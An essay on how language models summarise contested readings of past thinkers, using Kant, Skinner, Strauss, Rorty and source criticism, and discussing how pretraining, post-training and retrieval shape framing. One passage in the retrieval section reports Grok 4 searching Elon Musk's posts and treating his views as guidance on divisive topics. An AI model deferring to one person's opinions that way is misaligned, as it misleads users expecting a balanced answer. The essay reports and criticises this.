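# How Language Models Should Represent Contested Interpretations in Intellectual History

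## What a contested interpretation is, and how a model comes to repeat one

Intellectual history is the study of what people in the past thought and argued, and of how later readers took up their ideas. Historians often agree on which texts exist and when their authors wrote them, but disagree about what the authors meant. Many readers now encounter these disagreements through large language models, which are programs that learn to predict text from a very large body of writing and are then trained further to answer questions. A model that summarizes a thinker in two paragraphs has to either describe the disagreement or leave it out.

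The German philosopher Immanuel Kant's doctrine of transcendental idealism is a good example. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787), Kant argued that space and time are forms through which human beings perceive, and do not belong to the world as it is apart from us. He called the objects we meet in space and time "appearances". He called the world as it is apart from us "things in themselves", and held that we cannot know it. Readers have argued ever since about how appearances relate to things in themselves.

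On the two-world reading of Kant, appearances and things in themselves are different items. A table is something like a pattern in our experience, and mind-independent things that we never perceive lie behind that experience. On the one-world reading, there is only the table, which is an appearance when considered in relation to creatures who perceive in space and time and a thing in itself when considered apart from that relation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immanuel Kant* describes two versions of the one-world reading. Some defenders of that reading, of whom Henry Allison is the best known, think the difference lies in how we consider the object. Others, such as Rae Langton, think the object has two sets of properties, for instance those it has in relation to other things and those it has on its own.

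Kant wrote sentences that support each side. In 1781 he called bodies "merely appearances, hence also nothing other than a species of my representations" (a representation is a mental state). A few pages later he wrote that without the thinking subject "the whole corporeal world would have to disappear". In the 1787 preface he wrote that "the same objects can be considered from two different sides". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Transcendental Idealism*, which sets out these passages, doubts that any other major question about Kant's philosophy has found "so little consensus". Surveys of philosophers also show a split.

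### Facts, meanings and verdicts

When Kant published the second edition is a factual question, and the date is on the title page. What he meant by "appearance" is an interpretive question, and whether the doctrine is true, or even coherent, is an evaluative one.

In practice, people's judgment of whether a doctrine is sound affects how they interpret it. Kant says that we have sensations because objects affect us, and his early critic Friedrich Jacobi asked which objects these could be. If they are appearances, and appearances are mental states, then mental states cause the sensations they depend on. If they are things in themselves, Kant seems to apply the concept of a cause to things about which, by his own account, we know nothing. P. F. Strawson, writing in 1966, read Kant in roughly the two-world way and concluded that transcendental idealism was a blunder. Allison and others saw the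 same flaw in the doctrine on that reading, but took it as a sign that the reading was wrong.

The one-world reading also has problems, since it seems to make one object both spatial and not spatial. James Van Cleve objected that when he is wearing shoes, considering him apart from them does not make him barefoot.

Nobody in this dispute doubts the wording of the *Critique*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, commentators typically treat one group of passages as loose talk and build on the other, and nothing in the book identifies which group is the loose one. Other documents don't settle the dispute either. Kant rewrote the chapter that contains both of the 1781 sentences, and specialists disagree over whether he had changed his mind or only his presentation. In a letter of 1792 he complained that critics had taken his idealism to concern the existence of objects, when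 he meant only the form in which we represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this rules out only the stronger versions of the mental reading, leaving a weaker version on which objects in space owe their existence partly, and their basic physical properties wholly, to the content of our experience.

A contested interpretation is a reading of a thinker or movement on which informed specialists still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Many claims about Kant are not contested in this sense. He did not think that tables and chairs are illusions, and in 1787 he added a passage to deny it. Few specialists today read him as simply identifying bodies with our mental states, although several of his sentences seem to do so. Specialists can therefore disagree about a question while almost all of them reject some of the answers, and a good summary has to convey both facts.

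### Sources and framing

A primary source is a text or object from the time and people under study. Here the primary sources are the *Critique*, Kant's letters, and the *Prolegomena*, his shorter restatement of the *Critique*'s case. A secondary source is a later account that describes or interprets primary sources. Some texts can be either, depending on what the historian wants to know. The first review of the *Critique*, which Christian Garve wrote and J. G. H. Feder cut and reworked in 1782, is a primary source for how Germans received Kant but a secondary source for what the *Critique* means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the review as uncharitable and in places mistaken.

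The review is also an example of framing, which is the choice of questions, labels, heroes and causes through which an account presents its subject. Feder and Garve presented transcendental idealism as a return to George Berkeley, the Irish philosopher who held that bodies cannot exist without minds to perceive them. Kant replied furiously in an appendix to the *Prolegomena*, but their reading became the default for generations. Fichte and Schelling assumed it was correct and thought it was the reason philosophy had to move beyond Kant. The review had some basis in the text, so error alone does not explain its influence. It established the question readers then asked, which was how far Kant stands from Berkeley, and Kant addressed that question in several of his 1787 revisions.

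"One world or two" is also a framing, and perhaps not a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the related labels "one object" and "two object" unfortunate, because a "two object" reader need not pair each appearance with exactly one thing in itself. It finds "world" no better, since Kant uses that word in his own technical sense. It also describes scholars who hold that appearances depend on experience in the way Feder and Garve thought, but who still count only one object. A student who asks a model to choose between one world and two leaves those scholars out.

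### Three routes into an answer

A framing can reach a model's answer through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Most developers of leading commercial models publish little about that corpus, so the best evidence comes from open projects. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, breaks down a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Web pages make up 76.1 per cent of the mix, academic PDFs 13.6 per cent, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks together 0.04 per cent. Code and mathematics account for most of the rest, and the report does not list books separately.

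The filtering matters as much as the percentages. The Olmo team kept only web documents that contain English text, which would drop most copies of Kant's German. It then removed duplicates, cutting 38.7 billion web documents to 9.7 billion. This would reduce fifty sites' copies of the same old translation of the *Critique* to one or a handful, but keep fifty differently worded summaries of the two-world reading. The team also removed repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, roughly eighty words, keeping at least one occurrence of each. That would catch a much-quoted paragraph of Kant but not paraphrases of it. Finally, the team scored pages with a quality classifier, and high-scoring pages could appear in the mix more than once. The classifier's examples of good text came largely from chatbot conversations and ELI5, a collection of plain-language answers to questions, so it probably scores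 a friendly explainer on Kant higher than a page of Kant's own writing.

These effects on Kant are inferred from the recipe, but someone could check them because the training data is public. Each step of the recipe favours restatement in fresh English over the original.

A model can also come to repeat one contested interpretation through post-training, the further training that shapes how it answers. *Olmo 3* describes a typical sequence, in which the model imitates example answers, learns from pairs of better and worse ones, and then practises by reinforcement learning, where a score rewards good outputs. The judge of which answers are better may be a paid human rater or a second model that applies written principles. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, argue that post-training pushes models towards a single confident reading because it penalises hedging.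 This could happen with Kant, since a rater who has never read the secondary literature can tell whether an answer is clear but not whether it omits the views of half the specialists.

Automated raters introduce a different problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an OpenAI rubric for detecting political bias that relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", so the judging model has to determine which viewpoints are legitimate. On a question about Kant, its judgment would presumably depend on what it learned in pretraining, and a framing from the pretraining data could then also become a standard for grading answers.

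Their paper is a conceptual argument with illustrations and reports no measurements. The illustration closest to intellectual history comes from a tutorial for a chatbot made by Khan Academy, an education non-profit. When asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, the chatbot answered that it stood for "my yearning for the past" and for the hope of getting Daisy back. The example is a little unfair, since the chatbot was evidently speaking as Gatsby, and a character may be surer of a symbol than a critic should be. It also concerns a novel, where the symbol is deliberately open to interpretation, whereas Kant did not mean to be ambiguous.

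The remaining route is retrieval, in which the system searches for pages when the user asks a question and gives them to the model along with it. A framing can enter this way without any training. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite news reports that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched the platform X for Musk's own posts when users asked about divisive political topics, and treated his views as guidance. With Kant the effect would be milder and harder to notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the debate as one between one-world and two-world interpretations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy organizes it around whether appearances depend on the contents of experience, and treats the number of objects as a separate matter. Both are careful surveys by specialists, but if a model relied on whichever page ranked higher, the ranking would affect how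 it described the dispute. Retrieval can also counteract a framing, because it is the only route that can give the model whole paragraphs of Kant when it needs them to answer.

### Why the volume of commentary proves little by itself

Secondary accounts outnumber the works they describe because scholars keep writing about a work long after it is finished, as they still do with the *Critique*, which Kant finished in 1787. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites dozens of scholars on this one doctrine in the book. Textbooks, lecture notes, encyclopedia entries and study guides draw on those scholars' monographs and on one another.

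A model will not necessarily repeat whatever most of these accounts say. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) argues that models probably give mainstream answers about science most of the time, because the mainstream dominates the internet in technical fields. That is a sensible first guess, but it is weaker for disputed readings of a thinker, partly because there may be no single mainstream. The two-world reading had a long head start, the one-world reading has gained support since the 1980s, and much of the commentary describes both. More commentary in the training data may simply mean more examples of the disagreement.

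Developers also choose how much weight to give each kind of source. The Olmo team tripled the amount of code in its training data by repeating it, and used only about two thirds of the Wikipedia text it had. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes small research models whose training mix was 8.1 per cent books and 6.0 per cent Wikipedia. That Wikipedia share is well over a hundred times the share in the Olmo mix. Post-training and retrieval then further shape what the pretrained model says. Finding out whether repetition itself influences a model requires experiments that vary the repetition and keep everything else constant.

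### False consensus and false balance

An answer shows false consensus when it presents one reading as settled although specialists divide. On Kant it might run:

> Kant believed in two worlds, a world of appearances that exists in our minds and a hidden world of things in themselves. We can know only the first.

Serious scholars have defended something close to each clause, and a fact-checker could find a passage in the *Critique* for most of it, but the other side of the debate is missing. Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, describes a related fault called "interpretive misplacement": people treat a model's reading as the settled meaning although it comes without defensible alternatives or a way to trace it to the supporting passages. Razeghi puts part of the responsibility on the reader, who could ask for both. That is fair to a scholar but rather hard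 on a first-year student, who has no way of knowing that an alternative exists. Asking another model may not help either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that when several models converge on one reading, their agreement can create the illusion that only one reading is correct.

False balance is the opposite failure. It presents readings as equally supported when the evidence or the specialists clearly favour one:

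Scholars disagree about whether Kant thought that the objects around us are illusions, and both views have equally good support.

Kant's own denial in 1787 rules this out. The answer presents a rejected reading as one side of a real dispute. An even-handed account of the one-world and two-world readings would have the same form without making this mistake, so nobody can detect false balance from an answer's form without knowing the state of the debate. Training a model to hedge everywhere would therefore replace one failure with the other.

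Some evidence suggests that current models do not lean towards false balance by default, at least in science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who voiced scepticism about science, and found scores for false balance close to the bottom of the scale. Under pressure, one of the models, a Llama, increased its rate of language asserting a consensus from 0.066 to 0.185. Science often has a consensus to assert, but there is none on how to interpret Kant's appearances. A model that responded to a student's doubts by insisting more strongly on one would be wrong.

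## Rival methods for reading past thinkers

Some of the disagreement over Kant comes from readers wanting different things from him. Strawson, writing about the *Critique* in 1966, wanted to save the arguments he thought were good and leave out transcendental idealism. A historian who wants to know why Kant was so angry with Feder and Garve has to discuss transcendental idealism, because the quarrel was about it.

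Frazer, a political theorist, argues that historical and "presentist" readers of old political texts do not really disagree about method, because people who dispute a method share an aim and differ over how to reach it. Historical readers treat the texts as artifacts, while presentist readers look in them for insights that still hold. Frazer thinks the two groups disagree about which activity is worth more. If that is right, no summary is neutral by default. A two-paragraph summary can explain what a thinker was trying to do in his own time or assess whether he was right, but it has little room for both. A model also cannot simply follow the profession, since surveys find philosophers on both sides.

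### Skinner's four mythologies

The best-known case for the historical side is *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), a polemical essay by the Cambridge historian Quentin Skinner, originally titled "The Unimportance of the Great Texts".

Skinner's main target was the belief that readers can understand a classic text without studying its context. For example, the political theorist John Plamenatz, quoted in the New York Review of Books, thought that readers learn more about Machiavelli's and Montesquieu's arguments by weighing them repeatedly than by studying the circumstances in which the two men wrote. Erik Åsard, in *Quentin Skinner and His Critics*, sets out the four errors, or "mythologies", that Skinner blamed on this belief. Skinner also attacked historians who explain a text as merely the product of a society or a class.

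The mythology of doctrines starts when a historian expects every classic writer to have a doctrine on each standard topic. The historian then treats a stray remark as a doctrine, or criticizes the writer for not having one. In the 1320s, for example, Marsilius of Padua distinguished between the people who make laws and the ruler who carries them out. A historian looking for a doctrine can misread this as a theory of the separation of powers, which belongs to constitutional debates four centuries later.

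The mythology of coherence is the assumption that a writer's works must form a system. An interpreter who holds it and finds no system in David Hume's political essays rereads them until one appears. Treating Edmund Burke's writings as a single body of thought likewise assumes that he never changed his mind. Skinner called the result "a history of thoughts which no one ever actually succeeded in thinking".

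The mythology of prolepsis confuses what a work later came to mean with what its author was doing. Historians may fairly call John Locke a founder of liberalism because of what happened after him, but they cannot say he intended to found it. Quentin Skinner held that nobody in Locke's day could have set out to advance a liberal theory, because the language had no convention for doing so. Robert Lamb points out in *Recent Developments in the Thought of Quentin Skinner* that this objection does not depend on anything Locke wrote, such as his refusal to tolerate atheists.

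A historian falls into the mythology of parochialism by seeing a reference or an influence where there is only a resemblance. For example, the title page of Locke's *Two Treatises of Government* names his opponent as Sir Robert Filmer, who had derived the power of kings from Adam. A reader may still suppose that Locke wrote the book to answer Thomas Hobbes, because both men describe a state of nature.

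### What a writer was doing

Skinner took his alternative from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who observed that people do things by speaking. When a policeman tells a skater that the ice is thin, he utters a sentence with a meaning (a locutionary act), warns the skater (an illocutionary act), and may frighten the skater off the pond (a perlocutionary act). A bystander who understood the sentence but missed the warning would not have understood what the policeman was doing.

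Skinner thought that readers of old books often understand what a sentence means without knowing what its author was doing in writing it. His example is Machiavelli's remark that mercenary armies always undermine liberty. The words alone do not show whether Machiavelli was repeating a commonplace or attacking one. To find out, the historian first works out what a writer could conventionally have been doing with those words on that occasion, then compares the remark with what other people were writing to identify which of those things Machiavelli was doing.

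Skinner distinguishes an author's intentions from their motives. Machiavelli may have written *The Prince* because he wanted a job from the Medici, who ruled Florence. That would be a motive, and knowing it would not settle whether a given piece of advice was serious or ironic. Skinner counts whether the advice was serious as part of Machiavelli's intention, and thinks a reader has to know it to understand the work.

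### Objections and replies

Skinner denied that there are perennial problems in philosophy, and many critics disagreed. Joseph Femia replied that questions such as who should rule, and why, have come up ever since Plato. He added that if every past utterance were unique, historians could not compare anything and could "only pile up documents". Skinner had conceded in 1969 that questions might look perennial if framed abstractly enough, but Åsard complains that he gave no example. David Boucher found perennial issues in Skinner's own histories, including the danger that mercenaries pose to liberty.

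Skinner conceded in 1988 that some of his remarks on the subject "went too far". Lamb notes that the 2002 revision drops this concession and keeps the original denial. A historian who merged these statements into one settled position would commit the mythology of coherence. Andrew Lockyer's middle view seems easier to defend than either extreme. He describes the Western tradition as a series of different but related questions, in which writers read and reinterpret their predecessors.

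Another objection is that nobody can inspect a dead writer's intentions. Skinner answered that a writer who wants readers to recognise an intention has to rely on conventions they share, so the evidence is in the public language of the time. This works well for what a writer said but less well for what the writer left out. Skinner sometimes inferred from a writer's failure to use a standard argument that the writer was rejecting it, and Åsard objects that the omission alone does not show why the writer left it out. Other critics worried that a method based on conventions leaves no room for new ideas. Skinner called this a confusion, since a writer can work within conventions and still set out to subvert them.

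The objection Skinner answered least well is that context needs interpreting too. Historians have to choose which pamphlets, quarrels and institutions to set beside a text, and then interpret them. Judith Shklar found that Skinner's programme lacked "any explicit principles of selection". His ally John Dunn wrote that interpretation is always a problem of "closing the context", which describes the difficulty but doesn't solve it. Skinner himself accepted that historians must decide what to study by their own standards of what is rational and significant, so their present views affect which evidence from the past they use.

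The argument continues in Adrian Blau's collection *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas and beyond* (2026), which contains new critiques, two chapters on computational methods and a rejoinder by Skinner.

### The reader's standpoint

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer thought that readers could not set aside their own historical situation and were mistaken to try. In *Truth and Method* (1960) he argued that everyone comes to a text with prejudgments, many of them inherited from its earlier readers, and that no one could understand the text without them. Readers test these prejudgments by noticing where the text does not fit them. Gadamer described understanding as a "fusion of horizons", in which the reader's view of a subject changes through contact with the author's. He compared the reader to a judge, who understands a statute by working out what it requires in the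 case at hand.

Kant's reception is a good example of what he had in mind. Feder and Garve's review raised a question about Berkeley that shaped how later generations read the *Critique*, including readers who had never seen the review. A model trained on those later readers' commentary would pick up the same influence, but it is much less clear whether anything in its training corresponds to a reader finding that the text doesn't fit their expectations.

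Critics of Gadamer, notably the American literary theorist E. D. Hirsch, objected that if a work's meaning shifts with its readers, nobody can say that a reader has got it wrong. Gadamer did think that a reading fails if it cannot make sense of the whole text, but he offered no procedure for choosing between two readings that can.

### Writing under persecution

Skinner noted that writers sometimes disguise what they mean. Leo Strauss, a German émigré who taught political philosophy in the United States, considered this a central fact about the history of philosophy. In his essay *Persecution and the Art of Writing* (1941), he imagines a historian in a totalitarian state who has come to doubt the official account of religion. The historian publishes a long attack on the liberal view. Most of it is dull and full of quotations, but three or four lively sentences in the middle state the liberal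 case better than any liberal had. An intelligent young reader would notice them, but a censor would struggle to prove that the historian meant them.

A historian who accepts only explicit statements as evidence can never detect a writer who conceals their real opinion. If an author asserts something on every page and hints once that it is false, this historian will conclude that the author believed it. Strauss therefore insisted that an author's real opinion need not be the one expressed "in the largest number of passages". If he is right, even a perfect count of the statements in a thinker's own works can give the wrong answer about what the thinker believed.

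Strauss required reading between the lines to start from an exact account of the author's explicit statements, and he prohibited it where it would be less exact than ordinary reading. His rule about mistakes is much looser. If a master writer makes a blunder that would shame a clever schoolboy, Strauss thought it reasonable to assume that the blunder is deliberate. This rule lets an interpreter who already suspects a hidden teaching count the author's mistakes as evidence for it.

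Arthur Melzer collected testimony from antiquity to the Enlightenment that philosophers knew and approved of concealed writing. Some used it for protection, some for teaching, and others because they wanted radical change but doubted that their society was ready for a fully spelled-out programme. In *Philosophy Between the Lines*, a review of Melzer's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the reviewer considers it settled that philosophers wrote this way. Hints that an author does not fully mean a particular remark are very common, but a continuous hidden argument that replaces the explicit one is rare, and the reviewer could not find a good example in Melzer's book. Such arguments are most likely to be found in the work of medieval Jewish and Islamic philosophers. A summary of a major thinker can therefore usually present the explicit argument as the author's own and attribute a hidden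 one to the particular scholars who proposed it.

### Rorty's four genres

Many philosophers read past thinkers in order to argue with them. Rational reconstruction restates a past thinker's argument in present-day terms in order to assess it, and historians often accuse philosophers who use it of anachronism. The American philosopher Richard Rorty, in *The historiography of philosophy* (1984), thought that nobody had to choose between assessing past thinkers and understanding them in their own terms. He pointed out that historians of science say without embarrassment that Aristotle had a false model of the heavens, and also explain how the heavens looked to him. Philosophers should do both too, Rorty wrote, "but do them separately".

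Rorty thought historians might all come to agree on a historical reconstruction, such as what Locke would have said to Hobbes if Hobbes had lived a few decades longer, and that a lost manuscript of Locke's might confirm it. *Richard Rorty on the Historiography of Philosophy* (2014), a set of annotated extracts from the essay, adds that such a manuscript would confirm only the reconstruction of Locke, not that of Hobbes. Rorty saw no reason for rational reconstructions to converge, because a follower of Frege and a follower of Heidegger will each re-educate Plato differently before arguing with him. He was happy to say that Locke found out what he really meant in the *Second Treatise* only after conversations in heaven with Jefferson, Marx and Rawls.

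Skinner held that any account of what a thinker meant must be one the thinker could have been brought to accept as correct. Rorty accepted this rule for historical work. For rational reconstruction, which restates a thinker's arguments in present-day terms, he asked what an ideally reasonable and educated version of the thinker would accept.

Rorty recognized that the two genres are harder to keep separate than his slogan suggests. In a footnote he argued that they can never be independent, because a reader does not know much about what the dead meant before working out how much truth they knew. In the dispute over Kant, for example, Allison rejected a reading partly because it made Kant's doctrine look bad.

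Rorty's third genre is *Geistesgeschichte*, the large-scale story, such as Hegel's, of how people came to ask the questions they now consider important. He wanted to keep the first three genres and abolish the fourth, doxography. A doxographer starts with a list of great philosophers and a list of topics, and reports what each philosopher held on each topic. Nobody chose the philosophers with those topics in mind, so the two lists do not match. A historian covering philosophy from Thales to Wittgenstein, for example, has to explain why there is so little to report on epistemology in the sixteenth century.

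Rorty blamed the assumption that philosophy is a natural kind, a discipline that reaches the same deep questions in every age. He thought that today's questions may be better than our ancestors', but that our ancestors were not secretly asking today's questions.

Doxography has some merit. Femia's point about comparison applies here, since a student who wants to compare Hobbes and Locke on property needs a heading called "property". But fixed headings do harm when they lead the writer of a survey to invent a view for a thinker who had none on the topic, or to leave out a thinker's main question because no heading covers it.

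### Two summaries of *The Prince*

Machiavelli advised princes that they must learn when not to be virtuous. Skinner used this advice to illustrate his method, and a short summary of *The Prince* in his manner might run:

Renaissance advice-books told princes to be virtuous, but Machiavelli's told them to learn when not to be. He was attacking the genre's moral conventions, and readers who knew the other books would have recognised the attack.

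A rational reconstruction of the same advice might run:

> A ruler is responsible for people who will suffer if the state falls. A ruler who always keeps his word when others cheat will lose the state, so he sometimes has good reason to break his word. The argument also needs the premise that saving the state outweighs the wrong of breaking a promise, and Machiavelli does not defend that premise.

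The contextual summary and the reconstruction could both be accurate, but different evidence would count against them. If many earlier advice books gave princes the same counsel, that would count against the contextual summary without affecting the reconstruction's argument. That argument would lose a premise if rulers who break their word fell sooner than those who keep it, but this would not make the contextual summary less accurate. The reconstruction also has Machiavelli reason from a ruler's responsibility to those who would suffer, and he might not have accepted that as a description of his case.

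Doxography would produce something more familiar:

> Machiavelli had a pessimistic view of human nature, separated politics from ethics, and founded modern political science.

Each clause fills in a heading, and the last is prolepsis. A reader would not learn that the book belonged to a genre or what it argued.

Strauss's method would direct attention to details. In the Bible, David faces Goliath with a sling, but Machiavelli also gives him a knife. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece agrees that Machiavelli was playfully subverting scripture. It also points out that the knife supports his open argument that rulers should rely on their own arms. So the hidden hint here changes how a reader sees Machiavelli's attitude to the Bible, but would change little in either of the longer summaries.

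Anyone who grades a model's answer about *The Prince* needs to decide which of these tasks the model was supposed to perform. A grader who expects the reconstruction would mark the contextual summary as incomplete, and vice versa.

### Whether models lean towards the present

*Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model*, a 2025 essay in Inference Magazine, compares language models to the historians Skinner attacked. It argues that the models read the past through present-day meanings because of how developers train them.

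The essay's argument starts from pretraining, which doesn't label text by date and counts all tokens equally. Most of those tokens come from the last few years because the internet has grown so fast, so recent usage has the most influence on what a model learns about a word such as "rights". The essay grants that models can learn several senses of a word from context, but doubts whether they can follow slow changes of meaning.

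Recent text surely dominates the training data, but developers do not weight all text equally, as the Olmo team's filtering and repetition show. Old text also carries signs of its date in its spelling, its vocabulary and the people it mentions. To predict the next word of a pamphlet from 1689, a model needs the senses that words had then. Training therefore pushes the model somewhat toward learning those senses, though perhaps with too few examples to learn them well.

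The essay observes that multilingual models have come to represent the same concept in different languages with shared internal features. It suggests that models might likewise use the same features for Locke's "rights" and the rights in the Geneva Convention. The analogy is not very close. Sharing works across languages because the words mean nearly the same thing. The two senses of "rights" lead to different continuations, so a model that merged them would predict worse. Only examining a model's internal features or its answers could show whether it merges them.

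Inference Magazine argues that post-training pulls models towards the present even more strongly. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest as people understand those words now, and classic political writers would have defined harmlessness differently. This is a good reason to expect chatbots to have modern manners, but it is weaker evidence about how they will interpret Locke, because a tutor with modern manners can still explain an impolite old book correctly.

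The only test in the essay is informal. Its author asked some AI systems to explain Viking voyages using ideas that a Viking would have recognised. The answers contained Romantic ideas about the sublime in nature, which no Viking would have used. This result is informative because the author had explicitly asked for the Vikings' own terms. But the essay does not name the systems, reproduce the answers or say how many there were, and the models of 2025 are no longer current. The Vikings are also an unusually hard case, since they left few texts and Icelanders wrote down most of the sagas centuries later. For Machiavelli or Locke, a model can draw on the author's own books and on half a century of scholarship influenced by Skinner. The prompt also concerned sailors' motives, so it did not test how a model interprets a disputed text. Studies that have measured anachronism in models' answers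 offer better evidence on that.

Even if the essay is right about present-day meanings, doxography needs a separate argument, because a model could use every word in its seventeenth-century sense and still sort Locke's thought under a list of standard topics. One likely cause is that many encyclopedia entries and study guides use such headings. Another is that users often ask about a standard topic, such as what Machiavelli thought about human nature, and a helpful model answers in those terms. To separate these causes, a researcher could ask models an open question, such as what Machiavelli was doing in *The Prince*, and see whether the answers still use the standard headings.

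## How historians draw conclusions from biased accounts

A historian who reads *The Prince* in Skinner's way needs to know which advice books Machiavelli's readers knew. The other methods also depend on facts, if only about who wrote what and when, and those facts often come from people who took sides. Historians use source criticism to draw conclusions from such people's reports. The German historian Ernst Bernheim set out the procedure in an 1889 textbook. Langlois and Seignobos's *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898) gave French students a shorter and more polemical version. Marc Bloch, a French medievalist, returned to the subject in *The Historian's Craft*, which was unfinished when the Germans shot him in 1944.

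### Questioning a witness

Bernheim divided the work into external criticism, which establishes what a document is and where it came from, and internal criticism, which involves judging how much of it to believe. External criticism starts with origin and date. A poem credited to Saint Bonaventure cannot be his if it survives in eleventh-century handwriting, because he was born in 1221. A signature is much weaker evidence, since the forger Vrain-Lucas supplied the mathematician Michel Chasles with letters signed with the names of Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed they were genuine.

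The historian then looks for the document's own sources. If three chroniclers agree about an event, but two of them copied the third, the historian has only one independent account of it.

In internal criticism, historians assess a document one statement at a time. Langlois and Seignobos warned against sorting authors into good and bad and then believing everything the good ones wrote, since an honest author can be well informed about one thing and wrong about the next. For each statement, historians ask what the author could have known. A general who describes his own battle saw only part of it and took the rest from his officers. Someone who writes memoirs years later relies on memories that other memories may have blurred.

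Historians also ask what the author thought there was to gain by lying, and for whom, because people lie on behalf of a party or a church as well as for themselves. A common mistake is to ask instead what we would have gained by lying in the author's place.

A statement that damages its author's own cause deserves more trust than one that helps it, but only when the historian knows what effect the author wanted and which group he cared about. Charles IX of France declared himself responsible for the massacre of Protestants on Saint Bartholomew's Day in 1572, and Langlois and Seignobos took this as a boast rather than a confession. And a Protestant who accuses other Protestants may belong to a rival sect.

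Bloch got around the problem of motive by preferring evidence that nobody had produced to inform posterity, such as household refuse or business records. In *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004), the philosopher Aviezer Tucker agrees with Bloch's generation that Langlois and Seignobos had treated written texts as almost the only evidence. For an intellectual historian, the kind of evidence Bloch preferred might include a reader's marginal notes or a bookseller's orders.

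Silence is harder to weigh because most events leave no record and most records have perished, so the absence of any mention usually proves nothing. Historians who found no complaints from peasants in a period's archives used to conclude that the peasants were content. Langlois and Seignobos accepted an argument from silence in two situations: when an author set out to list every case and knew them all, or when the fact would have struck the author too forcibly to leave out. Bloch gave an example of silence that counts as evidence. Marbot, one of Napoleon's officers, wrote in his memoirs that he crossed the flooded Danube one night in May 1809 and seized prisoners from the Austrian camp. But when he applied for promotion a few weeks after that night, he listed his services and did not mention the crossing.

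The historian compares the accounts only after all this. When two accounts contradict each other, Langlois and Seignobos forbade settling on a midpoint. If one person says two and two make four and another says they make five, nobody should conclude that they make four and a half. Giving every reading equal space in a summary is much the same mistake. When accounts agree, partial agreement is better evidence than complete agreement. Two people who watch the same event notice different things and tell them in a different order, so accounts that match throughout probably come from one observer. If accounts match on a few points but otherwise differ, the matches are much harder to explain unless both accounts derive from the event.

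### Copying and shared errors

Historians learned to think about copies from scholars who edit old texts. In *Our Knowledge of the Past*, Tucker traces the modern historical method to biblical criticism, classical philology and comparative linguistics. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds that part of his history sound.

Suppose an editor has twenty manuscripts of a work whose original is lost. In one passage, eighteen of them have reading A and two have reading B. If scribes copied seventeen of the eighteen from the other one, those seventeen add no independent evidence for A, so the editor can't rely on the majority and has to choose between A and B on their merits.

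The editor compares mistakes to find out who copied whom. Correct readings are weak evidence of copying, because two scribes working separately from a good original would both preserve them. The scribes are unlikely, however, to make the same mistakes in the same places. Manuscripts that share a set of errors therefore descend from one another, or from a lost copy that already contained those errors, and the editor can use the pattern to draw a family tree. Tucker (2020), in *Philosophy of Historiography*, compares this with how a teacher judges identical exam papers. Identical essays point to copying, but identical answers in mathematics may only mean that the problem had one best solution. Biologists reason similarly when they infer common descent from useless features, such as the feathers of birds that cannot fly.

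Langlois and Seignobos called it inconceivable that several scribes would independently make exactly the same errors. That claim is too strong for a single error. Their own list of common slips includes repeating a syllable or leaving out a repeated one, and two tired scribes could easily do that to the same word. The argument becomes convincing when the shared errors are numerous or odd.

The editor can also use the family tree to decide which manuscripts to discard. Suppose manuscript C survives, and D, E and F descend wholly from it. The editor can already read in C whatever these copies share with it, and any differences are scribes' new mistakes or, at best, guesses. The copies therefore add nothing to C's evidence about the lost original. If C had been lost, the editor would keep all three, because they would be the only evidence of what it contained.

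A manuscript's age is a poor guide to its accuracy, since a sixteenth-century copy of a good lost manuscript can have fewer errors than a careless twelfth-century copy. Tracing a copy's descent is harder when the scribe mixed readings from two manuscripts, because the copy then has two sources.

The same reasoning applies to chronicles. The *Flores historiarum*, which Langlois and Seignobos thought perhaps the most popular of the English medieval chronicles, comes almost entirely from two earlier writers, so its popularity adds nothing to its authority. Software can now help find copies, but the historian still has to decide what counts as one, because wording alone doesn't settle the question. If fifty people paraphrased one textbook's account of Kant, a duplicate filter like the Olmo team's would keep most of their texts. A source critic would count all fifty as one account if the writers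 had consulted nothing but the textbook. An intellectual historian might still want all fifty as evidence of how widely the textbook's reading had spread.

### The arithmetic of testimony

Tucker argues that Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, best explains what historians do. It is easiest to follow with odds:

odds after an account = odds before it × (chance of the account if the claim is true ÷ chance of the account if the claim is false)

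Suppose a claim starts at even odds and five people report it. Each report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, the historian multiplies the odds by three five times and reaches 243 to 1, a probability of over 99 per cent. Now suppose four of the five copied the first without checking it. They would have written the same thing whether or not the claim was true, so only the first report changes the odds, raising them to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent.

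Real copyists fall somewhere in between. If each of the four checked a little, and so was 1.2 times as likely to repeat a true claim as a false one, the odds would come to about 6 to 1. The starting odds also matter. If a claim began at 100 to 1 against, five independent reports would bring it to only about 2.4 to 1 in favour.

Witnesses can also mislead in the same direction without copying anyone. *From Unreliable Sources*, Tucker's paper on intelligence analysis, points out that the losing side in a civil war will usually tell foreign powers that the enemy is weak, because it wants them to intervene. Suppose five partisans who have never met would each make a claim 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent if it were false. Their five reports together would raise the odds that the claim is true from even to only about 1.8 to 1.

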